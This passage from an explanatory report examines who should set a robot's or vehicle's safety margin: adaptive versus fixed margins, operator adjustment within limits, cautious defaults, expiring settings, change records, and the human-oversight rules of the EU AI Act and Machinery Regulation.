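| Workload (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy explored 14% more ground than the fixed rule and made 37% fewer requests. Multiplying the averages gives roughly nine unproductive requests per session with the fixed rule and four with the learned policy, so most of the requests it avoided would have been unproductive. The differences in area, number of requests and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in trust were not.

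The study supports using adaptive timing to keep a robot productive, but it does not show that adaptive timing keeps the robot safe. If a supervisor's help stopped the robot from falling but added no new ground, the request counted as a failure, both in training and in the results. To use this method for a safety margin, a designer would have to include harm in the training reward. In addition, most participants were novices, and the tests covered one kind of task in one environment.

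### Can people predict a margin that moves by itself?

Jiang, Paris and colleagues suggest that better performance did not bring more trust because the learned policy's triggers for requesting help were less obvious. The fixed rule asked for help when the robot had visibly stopped, as people expected. This is only a hypothesis, since the difference in trust may be due to chance, but it matches the main objection to adaptive margins.

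Suppose a robot half a metre wide increases its clearance from 50 to 80 cm on each side when its camera is dirty. It now needs a gap of 2.1 metres instead of 1.5. A supervisor who saw it use a 1.8-metre corridor yesterday will probably think it is broken when it stops at the entrance today.

Slow changes keep the margin close to what the operator last saw, and they make sense when the margin is growing. When it is shrinking, a visible step is safer, because small reductions can add up to a large one without being noticed. For example, a clearance that shrinks by 1 cm a day falls from 50 cm to 10 cm in 40 days, and the supervisor may not notice the change on any of them.

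Designers can also display each change and its cause, for example "clearance 80 cm, camera dirty". This helps only if the operator has time to read it, and some participants in the help-request study found it hard to watch several panels at once. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) write in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* that more information tends to raise trust but can also raise workload. They built a decision aid that varies how much it shows according to the person's estimated trust and workload, and report that this can improve team performance. The drawback is that the display then changes by itself, as the margin does.

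The most cautious approach is to change the margin only with the operator's consent. This is impractical in an emergency, and frequent requests lead to approval fatigue. A system could instead increase its margin without asking and request consent only to reduce it. Even an increase can be dangerous if it makes a truck brake hard in traffic or a robot back away from a wall into someone behind it, so the system would need to phase it in. No experiment seems to have compared these approaches, and the preference for asking only before a reduction rests on reasoning alone.

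### The case for the operator

The person on site knows things nobody could have programmed, for example that the corridor behind the door is closed to visitors today. A fixed margin has to suit the worst site the manufacturer can imagine, so it will be too large for most others.

Another reason to let operators adjust the margin is that it is unfair to hold someone responsible for a risk while denying her the means to reduce it. An American Tesla driver, for example, must pay her speeding tickets but can no longer set her own speed cap. This argument is stronger for letting operators add caution than for letting them remove it.

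Acceptance matters as well. A supervisor who can reduce the clearance at one doorway has less reason to switch the protection off everywhere.

### The case for a fixed margin

A supervisor who is behind schedule notices needless stops more than the collisions the margin prevented. If her employer measures completed inspections, she and her employer both have a reason to shrink the margin, and the people in the corridor have no say. A fixed margin protects the people in the corridor from that pressure and protects a supervisor whose manager tells her to speed up.

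Small, reasonable cuts to a safety margin can also add up to a large risk. If an operator starts with 2 metres of clearance and cuts it by 10% after every month without a collision, 56 cm remain after a collision-free year. Collisions are so rare that one month without any is weak evidence that the last cut was safe. Nobody seems to have tracked how operators' margins change over years, so we don't know how far they drift in practice.

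Operator discretion is easiest to defend when the operator bears the harm and gets frequent mild warnings, as with insulin targets, and hardest when strangers bear the harm and accidents are rare, as with a car's speed on a residential street. The inspection robot falls in between. In an empty tunnel, a bad setting mostly damages the owner's equipment, but in a busy factory it can injure someone who had no say in the setting.

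### Limits, defaults and settings that expire

Designers can let operators adjust a margin within fixed limits, which contain the effect of a bad choice. For example, CamAPS FX accepts no glucose target below 80 mg/dL, and Tesla's European speed offset now stops at 10%. Designers can use a measured trade-off curve to decide where to put a limit. The CamAPS FX curve would justify a limit of 90 mg/dL for ordinary use, because users with lower targets had too much low glucose.

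A cautious default protects people who have not yet learned how the system behaves. The Omnipod 5 algorithm doses conservatively until the patient replaces the first pump. Defaults probably also influence which settings people use later. About 70% of CamAPS FX users spent time in the target band that contains the default, more than twice as many as in any other band, though many may have kept the default because it suited them. No experiment seems to have assigned operators different default margins and followed what they did.

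Engineers can test a few presets thoroughly, while a continuous scale fits more people and situations. The F-16 programme moved from a height chosen by the pilot to two presets, and CamAPS FX offers a scale. No study seems to have compared the two directly for safety margins. A scale can also look more precise than it is. The preference value in *PATH* can be any number from −1 to 1, but the software combines only five estimates, so a slider would produce five different results.

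Risky settings can be made to expire. Herrmann argues that a temporary change should end after a set time or event, so that users cannot forget to switch back or wrongly believe they have done so. A heating system's party mode works this way, as does Tesla's European offset, which returns to zero whenever the car starts. The support for expiry comes from expert opinion rather than experiments. But if the clearance returns to 2 metres while the robot is still in the doorway, the robot is suddenly inside its own forbidden zone, so it would be safer for the setting to expire once the robot has passed through.

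A record of changes shows who moved a margin, when and by how much. CamAPS FX keeps such a record, which allowed the comparison of glucose targets, whereas Tesla's public crash data do not separate crashes by driving profile. No one has tested whether operators choose more carefully when they know their changes are recorded. They might instead avoid useful changes for fear of blame.

An off switch lets the operator continue when the protection fails, for instance when a sensor reports an obstacle that does not exist. F-16 pilots said having one helped them trust the system. An emergency stop, like the one on the control screen in the tunnel study, by contrast halts the robot, which leaves it safer in most situations. Switching off the protection removes the whole margin, so an expiry and a record are more important for it than for any other setting.

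### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. The article does not specify who should choose a decision threshold or how far it may move, so a system with a fixed margin and a good stop button could meet these requirements.

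These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as safety components.

Separate rules will probably apply to the inspection robot, because the same amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the act's provisions apply to products in that section, and Article 14 is not one of them. According to the online guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead add the act's high-risk requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. Machine makers would then have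 human-oversight duties under that regulation.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets tighter bounds than Article 14. It allows safety functions to change only within limits that the manufacturer has covered in its risk assessment, whether an operator or the machine makes the change. This is close to the division of control suggested for the doorway robot, with the manufacturer setting the outer limits.

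It is even stricter about remote supervisors of autonomous mobile machines. The remote supervisory function may only start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position and state. These actions are available only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself when following a remote order.

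This function does not permit a supervisor to cut the robot's clearance from 2 metres to 10 cm on her tablet. She could stop the robot at the doorway, but someone would have to change its clearance by another route, within the manufacturer's limits. The same regulation requires some other machines to be adjustable. A pesticide sprayer, for example, must have a means of changing the application rate easily, accurately and reliably.
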